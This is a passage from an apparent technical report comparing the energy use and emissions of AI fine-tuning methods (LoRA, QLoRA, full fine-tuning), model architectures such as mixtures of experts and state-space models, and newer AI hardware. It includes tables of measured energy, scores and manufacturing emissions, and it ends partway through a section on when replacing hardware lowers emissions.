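During training, the chips store several numbers for each trained parameter. The table shows a common arrangement for a 7-billion-parameter model, with rank-16 matrices added to every layer (about 40 million trained parameters). QLoRA is a version of LoRA that stores the frozen model in 4 bits per parameter instead of 16.

| Held in memory | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
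|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen parameters | None | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Trained parameters, 16-bit | 14 GB | 0.08 GB | 0.08 GB |
| Gradients (the corrections), 16-bit | 14 GB | 0.08 GB | 0.08 GB |
| More precise copy of the trained parameters, 32-bit | 28 GB | 0.16 GB | 0.16 GB |
| Two running averages of past gradients, 32-bit | 56 GB | 0.32 GB | 0.32 GB |
| Total | 112 GB | about 15 GB | about 4 GB |

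All three methods also need room for activations, the intermediate results that the chip keeps for the backward steps. Toktassyn and Park (2026), in *Efficient PEFT Methods with Adaptive Checkpointing for Vision Models and VLMs*, point out that activations take up most of the memory in training, so freezing parameters saves less memory than the table suggests. Developers can discard activations and recompute them when needed, but this repeats the first step and adds 2 FLOP per parameter. With recomputation, LoRA needs as much computation as full fine-tuning does without it. Toktassyn and Park's method, which recomputes only where memory is short, cut peak memory by 43% to 79% but raised energy use by 9% to 30%.

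Lower memory use can save energy indirectly. Full fine-tuning of this model doesn't fit on one 80 GB H100, while LoRA can fit on a 24 GB consumer card if the batches are small. When several chips each train on part of a batch, they have to combine their gradients after every step. Each chip has 14 GB of gradients in full fine-tuning but only 0.08 GB with LoRA.

Using half as many chips for twice as long takes the same energy, apart from savings on communication. Some developers don't reduce the number of chips. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers used the same four A100s for full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Using older chips can also increase energy use. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning took less energy per token on H100s and H200s than on earlier GPUs.

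### Where the other methods add time or serving costs

QLoRA saves the most memory but adds computation. It stores the model's weights as 4-bit numbers, which the chip can't multiply directly, so the chip converts them back to 16 bits each time it uses them.

Adapters are small extra layers between the frozen ones, and they slow down every query because they remain separate layers after training. LoRA avoids this if the developer adds the product of its small matrices, BA, to the original weights, W, after training. The resulting model has the same size and speed as the original. A company that serves many customized versions may prefer to keep the small matrices separate, so that one server can hold a single base model and switch between versions.

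Prompt tuning trains a few vectors that act as extra tokens at the start of every input. Prefix tuning is similar but adds vectors at every layer. Training with either method still has to pass the error back through the whole model, so neither saves more computation than LoRA. The extra tokens also increase the computation needed for each query. For example, 100 of them would lengthen a 500-token email by 20%.

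These methods can also perform worse than full fine-tuning. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) cites earlier results in which adapters kept 85% to 90% of full fine-tuning's performance and prefix tuning kept about 87%. BitFit, which trains only the constants that each layer adds to its output, kept 61% on translation.

Training only the upper layers saves more computation, because backpropagation can stop at the lowest trained layer. Ko tested this on Llama 2 7B with a method that trains selected columns of the existing matrices instead of adding new matrices.

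| Method | Training time | Score on a broad knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | None | 45.9 |
| LoRA, all layers | 7 h 17 min | 52.2 |
| Selected columns, all layers | 6 h 4 min | 52.0 |
| Selected columns, upper three-quarters of layers | 5 h 16 min | 52.0 |
| Selected columns, upper half of layers | 4 h 19 min | 47.1 |

Freezing the lowest quarter of the layers cut fine-tuning time by 13% with no loss in quality, close to the 12.5% that the FLOP count predicts. Freezing the lower half removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

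### What the energy measurements show

Akhmetzhanov and Park (2026) provide the most detailed comparison in *Energy- and Memory-Efficient PEFT Methods for Personalized On-Device SLMs on Consumer GPUs*. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on six tasks, using one RTX 4090, a consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory. The table gives the GPU energy and score (higher is better) for some of these runs.

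| Model and task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B, sentiment of film reviews | 178 Wh, 0.954 | 84 Wh, 0.959 | 147 Wh, 0.952 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, whether a sentence answers a question | 1,107 Wh, 0.942 | 677 Wh, 0.943 | 1,030 Wh, 0.939 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, similarity of two sentences | 48 Wh, 0.903 | 20 Wh, 0.795 | 33 Wh, 0.818 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B, whether a sentence answers a question | 781 Wh, 0.824 | 691 Wh, 0.917 | Not supported |

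LoRA used less energy than full fine-tuning in all 24 combinations of model and task tested. The saving was 37% to 58% for the transformers (TinyLlama and Qwen3) and 11% to 30% for the two Mamba models. QLoRA used 16% to 76% more energy than LoRA but still less than full fine-tuning.

For the transformers, LoRA saves more energy than the theoretical third, even though by Akhmetzhanov and Park's count it takes 67% as many operations as full fine-tuning. The extra saving probably comes from updating fewer parameters after each batch, a step that takes few operations but a lot of memory traffic. Nearly full memory may also have slowed some of the full fine-tuning runs. In the case with the 58% saving, full fine-tuning took almost four times as long as LoRA, and the chip drew only 229 W, compared with 367 W for LoRA. The gap might have been smaller on a chip with more memory.

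This may also explain why Ko found LoRA slower for TinyLlama while Akhmetzhanov and Park found it much faster. Ko used a data-centre chip and did not time the parameter updates.

BitFit gives further evidence that energy use doesn't follow the number of trained parameters. When fine-tuning TinyLlama on film reviews, BitFit trained one-fiftieth as many parameters as LoRA but used slightly more energy (91 Wh) and scored lower (0.920).

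Other studies found smaller savings or none:

- Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues (2026), in *EURO-5K*, trained BERT, a 110-million-parameter model, to find reporting duties in EU laws. Five training runs used between 0.065 and 0.076 kWh with either method, according to CodeCarbon. LoRA scored 0.773 and full fine-tuning 0.865.
- *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for HAR* (2025) reports that LoRA cut training time by only about 10% on small models that recognise physical activities, although it trained over 80% fewer parameters.
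- Wang, Singh and colleagues recorded GPU power in 1,788 fine-tuning runs, mainly on sets of four data-centre GPUs. QLoRA used more energy than both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

The last result conflicts with the RTX 4090 measurements. Memory is again the likely reason, since full fine-tuning of a small model barely fits on a 24 GB card but fits easily on four data-centre chips.

For models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, *EfficientLLM* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) ranks freezing layers best for energy and full fine-tuning worst. However, it reports energy in watts, which measure power, so a method that draws little power could rank well and still use more energy because it runs for longer.

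The choice of model can affect energy use more than the choice of fine-tuning method. In Koniaris and colleagues' study, tuning Llama 3.1 8B with QLoRA used about 0.2 kWh per run, roughly 14 times as much as one BERT run. Llama scored 0.891 and a fully fine-tuned BERT pre-trained on legal text scored 0.883, a difference within the margin of error.

### When LoRA learns less

LoRA needs 4 FLOP per parameter for each token, while full fine-tuning needs 6, so LoRA uses less computation unless it processes at least 50% more tokens. Whether it needs that many more depends on the training settings and the amount of data.

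Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best with a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Akhmetzhanov and Park used the same rate for both methods within each group of tasks, which probably put one method at a disadvantage. Thinking Machines also got worse results when they added LoRA only to the attention layers, as Akhmetzhanov and Park did for the transformers. Akhmetzhanov and Park also tested LoRA+, which raises the learning rate for LoRA's B matrix alone. When Qwen3 assigned tags to films, LoRA+ scored 0.699, compared with 0.579 for LoRA, and used 1% more energy. Full fine-tuning scored 0.723 but used 58% more energy than LoRA+.

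Thinking Machines found that LoRA, with good settings, matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded what the added matrices could store. It cites an estimate that models store 2 bits per trained parameter, and says typical text contains about 1 bit per token. The 40 million parameters in the memory example could therefore store about 80 million bits. A dataset of 100 million tokens contains up to 100 million bits, but the model doesn't have to memorise all of it, so LoRA would probably be adequate. Continued pre-training on 10 billion tokens would involve about 10 billion bits, more than 100 times what the matrices could store.

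Reinforcement learning provides only about 1 bit of information per answer, and LoRA matched full fine-tuning in this setting even at rank 1. But the energy saving is smaller than in training on existing text, because the model must also generate its own training answers. Generation takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token with either method, so LoRA reduces the total from 8 FLOP to 6, a saving of at most a quarter.

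### Fine-tuning or a longer prompt?

A developer can also skip training and put instructions and examples in the prompt. This uses no energy in advance, but the model has to process the extra text with every query. LoRA takes 4 FLOP per parameter for each training token, and reading a prompt takes 2 for each prompt token, so the two use equal computation after this many queries:

queries ≈ 2 × training tokens ÷ extra prompt tokens

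If the alternative to LoRA is a prompt 2,000 tokens longer, training on 100 million tokens breaks even after 100,000 queries, and training on 1 million tokens breaks even after 1,000. Using 20 training runs to find good settings would multiply either number by 20. Servers that cache repeated prompts would also delay the break-even point, because they don't process the whole prompt again for each query.

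Prompting may also give worse results. Koniaris and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B five examples in each prompt, and it scored 0.762, compared with 0.891 after QLoRA. They tried only one prompt, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

For images, a strong general model sometimes makes fine-tuning unnecessary. Toktassyn and Park found that DINOv2, a large image model, correctly classified 91.7% of the images in a standard test without fine-tuning. Their best fine-tuned model reached 89.7% and needed far more energy. But DINOv2 is around ten times the size of the fine-tuned models, so it needs more computation for each new image.

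Using the model can also cancel the energy LoRA saves in training. On the film reviews, TinyLlama used 29% more energy per pass through the test set after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, and 2.5 times as much after QLoRA. A merged LoRA model would do the same arithmetic as a fully fine-tuned one, so the researchers probably left the small matrices separate. At those rates, the extra energy would cancel LoRA's training saving after about 860 passes, and QLoRA's after 54.

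The choice therefore depends on the amount of training data, the available memory and the number of queries:

| Situation | Best choice for energy |
|---|---|
| Few queries, or instructions that change often | A prompt |
| Many similar queries and a small or medium-sized dataset | LoRA, merged into the model before use |
| A model too large for the available chips | QLoRA, if a smaller model can't do the job |
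| Billions of tokens of new text | Full fine-tuning |
| A narrow task with plenty of examples | A much smaller model, with either LoRA or full fine-tuning |

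## Which model architectures need less energy for the same quality?

A model's architecture specifies what kinds of layers it has, how large they are, and which of them process each token. Some architectures need several times less arithmetic than others to reach the same quality, but their electricity savings are usually smaller. Comparisons often go wrong because they mix up four measures.

| Measure | What it counts | What it mainly determines |
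|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Every number the model stores | Memory, and so the number of chips |
| Active parameters | The numbers the model uses for one token | FLOP per token |
| FLOP | Arithmetic operations | The shortest possible running time |
| Measured energy | Electricity drawn | Operational emissions |

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the GPU energy that 46 models used to produce text, images and video. One version of the language model Qwen 3 uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. It does about a tenth of the arithmetic of the dense 32-billion-parameter version, but its energy use per token was only 3.56 times lower. Another version, which uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token, does less arithmetic than the dense model but used more energy because it needs more chips to hold all its parameters.

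A smaller model can also use more energy than a larger one. The image generator Hunyuan-DiT has 1.5 billion parameters and used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8.1 billion, mainly because Hunyuan-DiT refines each image in 50 steps instead of 28.

### How a mixture of experts works

Both of the sparse Qwen models are mixtures of experts. Ling-mini-beta, a test model from the Chinese company Ant Group, shows how the design works. In most of its layers, 384 small experts replace the single feed-forward block of a dense model. Each token then goes through four steps:

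1. The attention part of the layer processes the token, as in a dense model.
2. A small matrix called the router gives each expert a score for this token.
3. The 12 experts with the highest scores process the token, along with one shared expert that processes every token.
4. The layer averages the experts' outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

Only 13 of 385 experts (3.4%) run for each token. The active share of all parameters is higher, at 4.9%, because attention and some other parts run for every token.

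In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained this model and a dense one on the same trillion tokens. The FLOP formula from the first section gives each model's training computation if we count only active parameters.

| | Ling-mini-beta | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 17.5 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Active parameters | 0.85 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Training computation | 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
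| Memory for parameters at 16 bits | 35 GB | 12 GB |
| Average test score | 45.5 | 44.0 |

The sparse model needed 7.2 times less computation and had a slightly better average. It would be misleading to compare it with a dense model that has the same 17.5 billion parameters, which would have needed 21 times as much computation but would probably have been a better model.

### Matched comparisons in training

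How much a mixture-of-experts model saves depends on its design. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier model, DeepSeekMoE, that matched a dense 7-billion-parameter model with 2.8 billion active parameters, only 2.5 times fewer. In their own experiments with over 300 models, the advantage grew as the share of active parameters fell and as training compute rose.

*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) compares a dense model with a sparse mixture-of-experts model that has 6.9 billion parameters in total. Both have 1.3 billion active parameters. The dense model averaged 60.3 on nine tests after training on 4 trillion tokens. The sparse model reached that level after about 500 billion tokens, using about an eighth of the computation. But the dense model was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, far more than is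 efficient for training. The sparse model's advantage would have been smaller against a larger dense model trained on less text.

Sparse models can also outperform dense ones without using more memory. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compared dense and sparse models with the same total parameters and training computation. The sparse models did best with about 20% of their parameters active, and at that share they beat the dense ones. Such a model processes roughly five times as many tokens for the same computation, so the researchers reused text to avoid needing a larger dataset. This design saves no computation in training, but when people use the model, each token takes about a fifth of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same size needs.

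These comparisons count FLOP, but sparse models use chips less efficiently than dense ones. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on H100s by training models with up to 590 million active parameters.

| Experts per layer | GPU-hours for the same FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.17 |
| 16 | 1.44 |
| 32 | 1.69 |

Average utilisation fell from 35.7% for the dense models to 22.0% for those with 32 experts. If Ling-mini-beta had the same 1.69-fold overhead, its 7.2-fold saving would shrink to 4.3-fold in chip-hours. The energy saving would probably be between the two, since underused chips draw somewhat less power.

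Dag and colleagues did not tune their software for speed, so better code should reduce the overhead. Vooturi and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter model 1.71 times faster by replacing a standard implementation of the experts with their own.

Few developers disclose enough to check these ratios on large models. Meta's figure for Llama 4 combines two mixture-of-experts models. Among small models, *Puro-2B* (2026) reports 22,500 GPU-hours for training its own model and cites the H100-hours on Llama 3.2 3B's model card, but it has to rely on token counts for the Qwen and Gemma models.

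### Memory, communication and small batches

A mixture of experts must keep every expert in memory, because the router may send a token to any of them. In large models, the experts are on different chips, so each layer has to send tokens to the right chips and collect the results. If the router uses a few experts more than the rest, the chips that hold the rest wait. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes balancing this load as a research problem in itself.

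Small batches cause a further loss. Suppose a server running Ling-mini-beta generates one token for each of 32 users at once, and the router is equally likely to pick any expert. It sends each token to 12 of the 384 experts, so each expert receives an average of one token. About 64% of the experts receive at least one, so the chip reads most of the model from memory but does very little work with each part. A dense model would use every parameter it read for all 32 tokens. The sparse model needs about 1,000 users at once to use its experts as fully.

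Memory limits can prevent batches that large. On one H100, Chung and colleagues could run GPT-OSS 120B, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, with at most 64 requests at a time. With two H100s, they could run 2,048 at a time, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68% even though twice as many chips were running.

The evidence on small devices, which usually serve one user, is mixed. In *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026), Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues ran four models on an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer with 8 GB of memory.

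| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens per second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.0 billion | 1.0 billion | 33.4 | 0.45 J |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 24.6 | 0.56 J |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0 billion | 2.0 billion | 15.4 | 0.93 J |
| OLMoE (mixture of experts) | 1.3 billion | 6.9 billion | 22.9 | 0.96 J |

The researchers conclude that energy use on devices like the Jetson follows total parameters. Their figures don't fit this conclusion well, since OLMoE has more than three times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B but used almost the same energy. The 0.96 J per token reported for OLMoE may also be too high. At the reported speed and average power of 8.5 W, generating a token would take OLMoE 0.37 J, compared with 0.34 J for Llama. The rest must have been used for something else, perhaps reading the prompt or loading the model, although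 the researchers say they excluded loading. OLMoE also filled the Jetson's memory.

*Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) tested OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on another portable device and found that it used about as much energy as dense models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. A mixture of experts can therefore work well for a single user if it fits comfortably in memory.

### Attention and long texts

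Standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. By the rule in the first section, these comparisons take as much arithmetic as the rest of the model when the number of tokens is 12 times the model's width. That is about 49,000 tokens for a width of 4,096, and 18,000 for a width of 1,500, which is typical of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Making attention more efficient saves little energy on texts shorter than a few thousand tokens.

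Attention also takes up memory. The model caches two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this cache takes 0.5 MB per token at 16 bits, or 26 GB for a text of 50,000 tokens.

Several changes to attention reduce one or both of these costs:

- **Grouped attention** lets several attention heads (parts of the layer that compare tokens in different ways) share the same keys and values. If 32 heads share 8 sets, the cache shrinks from 26 to 6.6 GB. The number of comparisons stays the same.
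- **Compressed attention** stores a shorter summary of each token's keys and values, at the price of some extra arithmetic to use it.
- **Sliding-window attention** compares each token only with the most recent ones. With a window of 4,096 tokens, a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 12 times fewer comparisons. Texts shorter than the window gain nothing, and the layer can't look directly at anything older, so developers often keep some layers with full attention.

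A smaller key-value cache saves energy mainly by allowing larger batches. Chung and colleagues ran the dense Qwen 3 32B on a single B200 chip. In ordinary conversation, with answers of about 600 tokens, it could serve 512 requests at once and used 0.151 J per token. On science problems, with answers of about 7,000 tokens, the cache left room for only 128 requests, and energy rose to 0.312 J per token. Grouped or compressed attention, which shrink the cache, can therefore be worthwhile even at lengths where comparing tokens takes little compute.

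State-space layers replace attention altogether. Instead of storing every earlier token, they keep a block of numbers of fixed size, called the state, and update it with each new token:

new state = A × old state + B × token

output = C × new state

In a state-space model, the matrices A, B and C control how quickly old information fades from the layer's state, what the layer takes from the new token, and what it reads out, respectively. The work per token stays constant however long the text is. But the state can't hold everything, so these models are worse at finding an exact detail from much earlier.

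Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size state. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) describes the hybrid version of Olmo 3, which has one attention layer after every three recurrent layers.

*Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (Mitra, Karami et al., 2025) compared the energy use of a transformer, a state-space model and a hybrid on an RTX 4090. The transformer used the least energy for texts shorter than about 16,000 tokens. At 57,000 tokens, it used 1,492 J, compared with 613 J for the hybrid and 370 J for the state-space model. For wider models, the crossover should come at a longer text length, because attention makes up a smaller share of their arithmetic at any given length.

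The state-space model saved energy but lost much of the quality. On a broad knowledge test, Mamba-2 1.3B scored 36.3%, while the transformer Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 61.1%. The hybrid Falcon-H1 1.5B scored slightly higher than the transformer on a truthfulness test, 49.4% against 47.1%. Different developers trained these models on different data, so architecture explains only part of the gaps.

Hybrids can also take more GPU time to train. *LinMix* (2026) reports 272 GPU-hours for a hybrid with 1 billion parameters and 233 for a standard model trained on the same 32 billion tokens, with no special tuning of the software for either. A company that mostly processes short emails would use this extra 17% of GPU time in training and save no energy later.

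### Small models for a single task

A developer who needs a model for only one task can choose a much smaller one. In the test on EU laws described in the previous section, a BERT pre-trained on legal text did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B. Llama has 73 times as many parameters but used only about 14 times as much energy per fine-tuning run, so comparing parameter counts alone would overstate the energy saved by using the smaller model.

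Small models lose more quality when the task is open-ended or the inputs vary widely, and each new task needs its own training data. Patterson and colleagues point out that a large general model such as GPT-3 doesn't need retraining for every new task.

A small model that is rarely used can also waste electricity while its server sits idle. In the earlier example of sorting 500-token emails, at 40% utilisation and 1.1 kW per chip, processing the text of one email takes about 19 J with a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.8 J with a 300-million-parameter one. But a dedicated server that draws 80 W when idle, like the one López-Rauhut and colleagues measured, uses 6.9 million J a day even if it processes no emails. If the large model would otherwise run on a busy shared server, the small one saves energy only above about 370,000 emails a day. Running several small models on one machine, or on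 computers that are already on, largely avoids this problem.

### When does searching for an architecture pay off?

An architecture search reduces total energy use if the design it finds saves more energy in later training runs than the search used. The search that found the Evolved Transformer used 7.5 MWh, and Google's later search for Primer used 6.2 MWh. According to Patterson and colleagues, the Evolved Transformer trained about 1.3 times as fast as the original Transformer for the same quality, and Primer 4.2 times as fast.

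They argue that a search saves energy overall if people train the resulting model "more than a few times", but their own figures imply many more runs for small models. The Evolved Transformer search released 1,347 times as much CO2e as one training run of the resulting model, which implies that the run used about 5.6 kWh. Each run saves 1.7 kWh compared with the original Transformer, so the search breaks even after about 4,500 runs. Primer saves more per run and breaks even after about 500.

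Training one large model with a more efficient architecture can save more energy than the search for that architecture used. Google trained Meena, a large chatbot, with the Evolved Transformer and saved about 112 MWh, 15 times the energy used to find the architecture. The architecture can also save energy when the model is used. But this search was successful, and a fair estimate of the average saving would include searches that found nothing useful.

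Developers of mixtures of experts now search for designs more systematically, by training many models and fitting curves to the results, which takes far more energy. Li and colleagues trained nearly 200 models with 2 billion parameters and over 50 with 7 billion. The budgets they give for each size imply a total of about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's training. Under the assumptions of the first section's worked example, that is about 255 MWh, or 100 tonnes at 400 g/kWh. A design that cut computation by 5% in a single training run the size of Apertus would save as much energy. The researchers also published their models, so other developers can use the results without repeating the experiments.

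### Energy to reach a stated quality

The fairest way to compare architectures is to set the quality that a task requires, exclude the models that fall short, and compare the energy of the rest:

energy per answer = training energy ÷ number of answers + tokens per answer × energy per token

The energy used per answer depends as much on the number of tokens as on the energy per token. Qwen 3 32B used 95 J per answer in conversation and 2,192 J per answer on science problems, where it wrote out its reasoning first. A sparse model that uses 3.56 times less energy per token has no advantage if its answers must be 3.56 times as long to be equally accurate.

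Quality depends on more than architecture. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Qwen2.5 7B gave better answers and used less energy than Llama 3.1 8B on the portable device tested, although both are dense transformers of similar size.

The choice of test can reverse a ranking. Ling-mini-beta and its dense rival have similar averages but very different scores on individual tests.

| Test | Dense model | Ling-mini-beta |
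|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning problems) | 48.0 | 35.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 63.6 | 60.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 68.6 | 75.2 |
| HumanEval-Plus (programming) | 35.4 | 51.8 |

The size of the saving depends on the test and the score a developer needs. The sparse model never reached 48 on BBH, so it offers no saving to a developer who needs that score. It ended well above 35 on HumanEval-Plus, so the saving may be more than sevenfold if 35 is enough. In Vooturi and colleagues' comparison, the sparse model needed an eighth of the computation to match the dense model's average score. On the broad knowledge test, the dense model was still at the level of random guessing after 4 trillion tokens, while the sparse model had reached 47.3%.

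## When does newer or specialised hardware lower emissions?

A newer chip usually needs less electricity for the same arithmetic, but manufacturing it emits greenhouse gases. The electricity it saves can offset those emissions within months in a busy data centre on ordinary electricity, but may never do so in a lightly used workstation on clean electricity.

### What specialisation removes

A general-purpose processor uses most of its energy to fetch and decode the instruction for each operation and to move the numbers to and from the arithmetic circuit, rather than to do the arithmetic itself.

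A matrix unit spreads this overhead over many operations by multiplying whole blocks of numbers with one instruction. Several generations of Google's TPUs use a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers. Each number passes from one multiplier to the next, so the chip reads it once and uses it 128 times. Using fewer bits also saves energy, because a multiplier with half as many bits needs roughly a quarter of the circuitry. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor in the same package, so parameters travel a shorter distance. Google also designed its Ironwood TPU to minimise data movement, according to insideHPC's *Google Launches ‘Ironwood’ 7th Gen TPU* (2025).

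Specialised hardware is less flexible. A matrix unit does little for work that isn't matrix multiplication, and an old program may not use it at all.

López-Rauhut and colleagues measured the combined effect on eight Nvidia cards from five generations. The Turing cards of 2018 and 2019, the first in the test with matrix units, processed about five times as many images per joule as the Pascal cards of 2016 and 2017. The cards from 2020 and 2023 processed about twice as many per joule as the Turing cards. Part of each gain came from software that the older cards couldn't run well. For example, mixed precision made training about half as fast on the Pascal cards, so the researchers didn't use it on them.

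### Peak figures and measured ones

Advertised comparisons of peak speed often use different number formats for different machines. Google said that 9,216 Ironwood chips had over 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* points out that El Capitan's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, while Ironwood's is for 8-bit.

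Nvidia says its B200 can be up to 15 times as energy-efficient as the H100 for inference. Peak 16-bit speed rose by a factor of about 2.3, while maximum power per chip rose from 700 to 1,000 W, so 16-bit arithmetic per watt improved only about 1.6-fold. The rest of the claimed gain must come from shorter number formats, more memory, faster links between chips, and the test conditions. Developers who train in 16 bits should therefore expect an efficiency gain closer to 1.6-fold than 15-fold.

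Other cloud companies design their own accelerators, such as Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia. A chip for inference only can be more specialised, because it doesn't need to store gradients or exchange them with other chips. Google's *Tensor Processing Units* lists two eighth-generation chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference and reinforcement learning. It advertises 80% more performance per dollar for the 8i, but that figure doesn't measure energy use. To compare such chips fairly, a buyer would have to run the same model on each, at the same quality and response time, and measure the whole server's energy use.

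Neuromorphic and analogue chips are more radical designs, meant to avoid moving data at all. Neuromorphic chips calculate only when a signal arrives, and analogue chips multiply by passing currents through the memory cells that hold the parameters. Most working demonstrations have run small networks already trained on ordinary chips, so neither design is yet practical for training a large language model.

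### Google's life-cycle study of its TPUs

In 2025, Google engineers published a life-cycle assessment of five TPUs, which adds up emissions from raw materials to disposal. Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, call its first-hand manufacturing data the most comprehensive published for AI hardware, but note that it covers only greenhouse gases. The study introduced a measure called compute carbon intensity:

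compute carbon intensity = (operational + embodied emissions) ÷ FLOP performed

The divisor is the number of operations the chips performed in service, not the number they could have performed at peak speed. *AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026) updated the figures with a month of power readings from Google's entire TPU fleet. The table gives operational emissions before subtracting Google's purchases of clean energy. One exaFLOP is 10^18 operations.

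| Chip | Operational emissions per exaFLOP |
|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 793 g |
| TPU v5p | 712 g |
| Ironwood | 195 g |

Embodied emissions, which here include the host computer and a share of the data centre's construction, make up 8% of Ironwood's total. That implies about 17 g per exaFLOP. Once Google subtracts its clean energy purchases, the embodied share rises to 23%.

These measurements show that peak efficiency figures can be far higher than what chips achieve in practice. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces major computing boost with Ironwood chip, new hypercomputer upgrades* repeats Google's figure of 29.3 trillion operations per second per watt. At a carbon intensity of 400 g/kWh, 195 g per exaFLOP corresponds to about 0.6 trillion operations per second per watt, roughly a fiftieth of Google's figure. Counting 16-bit instead of 8-bit operations explains a factor of two. The rest of the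 gap comes from host computers, cooling, and the time chips spend below full speed.

Better use of existing chips can match the gain from a new generation. Over 15 months, the compute carbon intensity of the older TPU v5e fell by 43%, to 228 g, while its average utilisation rose by 72%. If the chip's hourly emissions had stayed the same, the extra utilisation alone would have produced a 42% fall. Trillium, the generation after it, stood at 125 g, or 45% lower than the v5e. (These two figures count clean energy purchases, so they don't belong in the table above.)

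The measure is limited because it counts operations rather than finished tasks. Huang and Patterson credit mixture-of-experts models with some of the improvement. But doing fewer operations per token lowers both the numerator and the denominator, and the lower utilisation of these models would worsen the result.

An Ironwood chip emits more in total than the v5p chip it replaces. It did five times as much work with 3.7 times lower emissions per operation, so each chip was responsible for about 35% more emissions. Google's emissions fall only if it installs fewer chips than it otherwise would have.

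### What making a GPU emits

Published estimates of the emissions from making GPUs come from the manufacturer, from researchers who take cards apart, and from formulas based on chip area and memory. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) uses a formula and compares its results with the other two kinds of estimate.

| Card | Emissions from manufacture | Basis |
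|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | 123 kg | Formula |
| A100, 40 GB | 126 kg | French environment agency, partly from a teardown |
| H100 | 225 kg | Formula |
| H100, 80 GB | 164 kg | Nvidia, one-eighth of an eight-GPU board |
| B200, 180 GB | 284 kg | Nvidia, one-eighth of an eight-GPU board |

Nearly half of the gap between the two H100 figures comes from different memory sizes. The formula adds 1.84 kg per gigabyte, so the 176 kg that Morand and colleagues attribute to memory corresponds to a 96 GB version of the card. Nvidia's *PCF Summary for HGX H100* lists 640 GB for the board, or 80 GB per card. With 80 GB, the formula would give 197 kg for the whole card.

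The sources disagree more about which part of the card accounts for the emissions. For the A100, the formula attributes about 60% of the total to memory and 13% to the processor. Morand and colleagues describe this as consistent with the teardown by Falk's team, even though they cite the teardown as attributing roughly 90% of emissions to the processor and 10% to memory. For the B200 board, Nvidia attributes 49% to memory and 28% to processors and other chips. Until researchers settle the split, it's hard to know whether a card with less memory or one with a smaller processor would reduce emissions more.

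Nvidia also reports that embodied emissions per operation fell by 24% from the H100 to the B200, from 0.66 to 0.50 g per exaFLOP, even though total embodied emissions per board rose by 73%. The 0.50 g figure matches four years of continuous use at a peak speed that assumes half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. At 40% of the ordinary peak speed, the figure would be 2.5 g. Google's figure of 17 g is higher partly because it reflects actual use and includes the host computer and the building.

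Manufacturing the rest of a system can emit more than manufacturing its GPUs. *Green500* (2026) estimates that manufacturing Kuma, a cluster of 80 servers with H100s, emitted 387 tonnes, including emissions from its network, storage and spare parts. This is about 1.2 tonnes per GPU, at least five times the estimates for the card alone. Spread over six years of constant use, it amounts to 23 g per GPU-hour, compared with 40 to 500 g from electricity, depending on the grid.

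Electricity use still accounts for most of the climate impact of a heavily used GPU. For an A100 running at full power for three years in France, where most power is nuclear, Falk and colleagues attribute 87% of emissions to electricity use. For the training of GPT-4 in Iowa, the share was 96%. An ordinary server draws much less power, so manufacturing makes up a larger share of its emissions. *Energy-Aware Workflow Execution* (2025) cites an assessment of a Dell server in which manufacturing and electricity use contributed about equally over four years.

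### The replacement rule

Someone who already owns a working machine can either keep it or replace it. The emissions from making the old machine have already happened, so they are the same in both cases and cancel out. What remains is the new machine's manufacture on one side and the difference in electricity on the other. Replacement lowers emissions when:

embodied emissions of the new hardware < yearly operational saving × years of use

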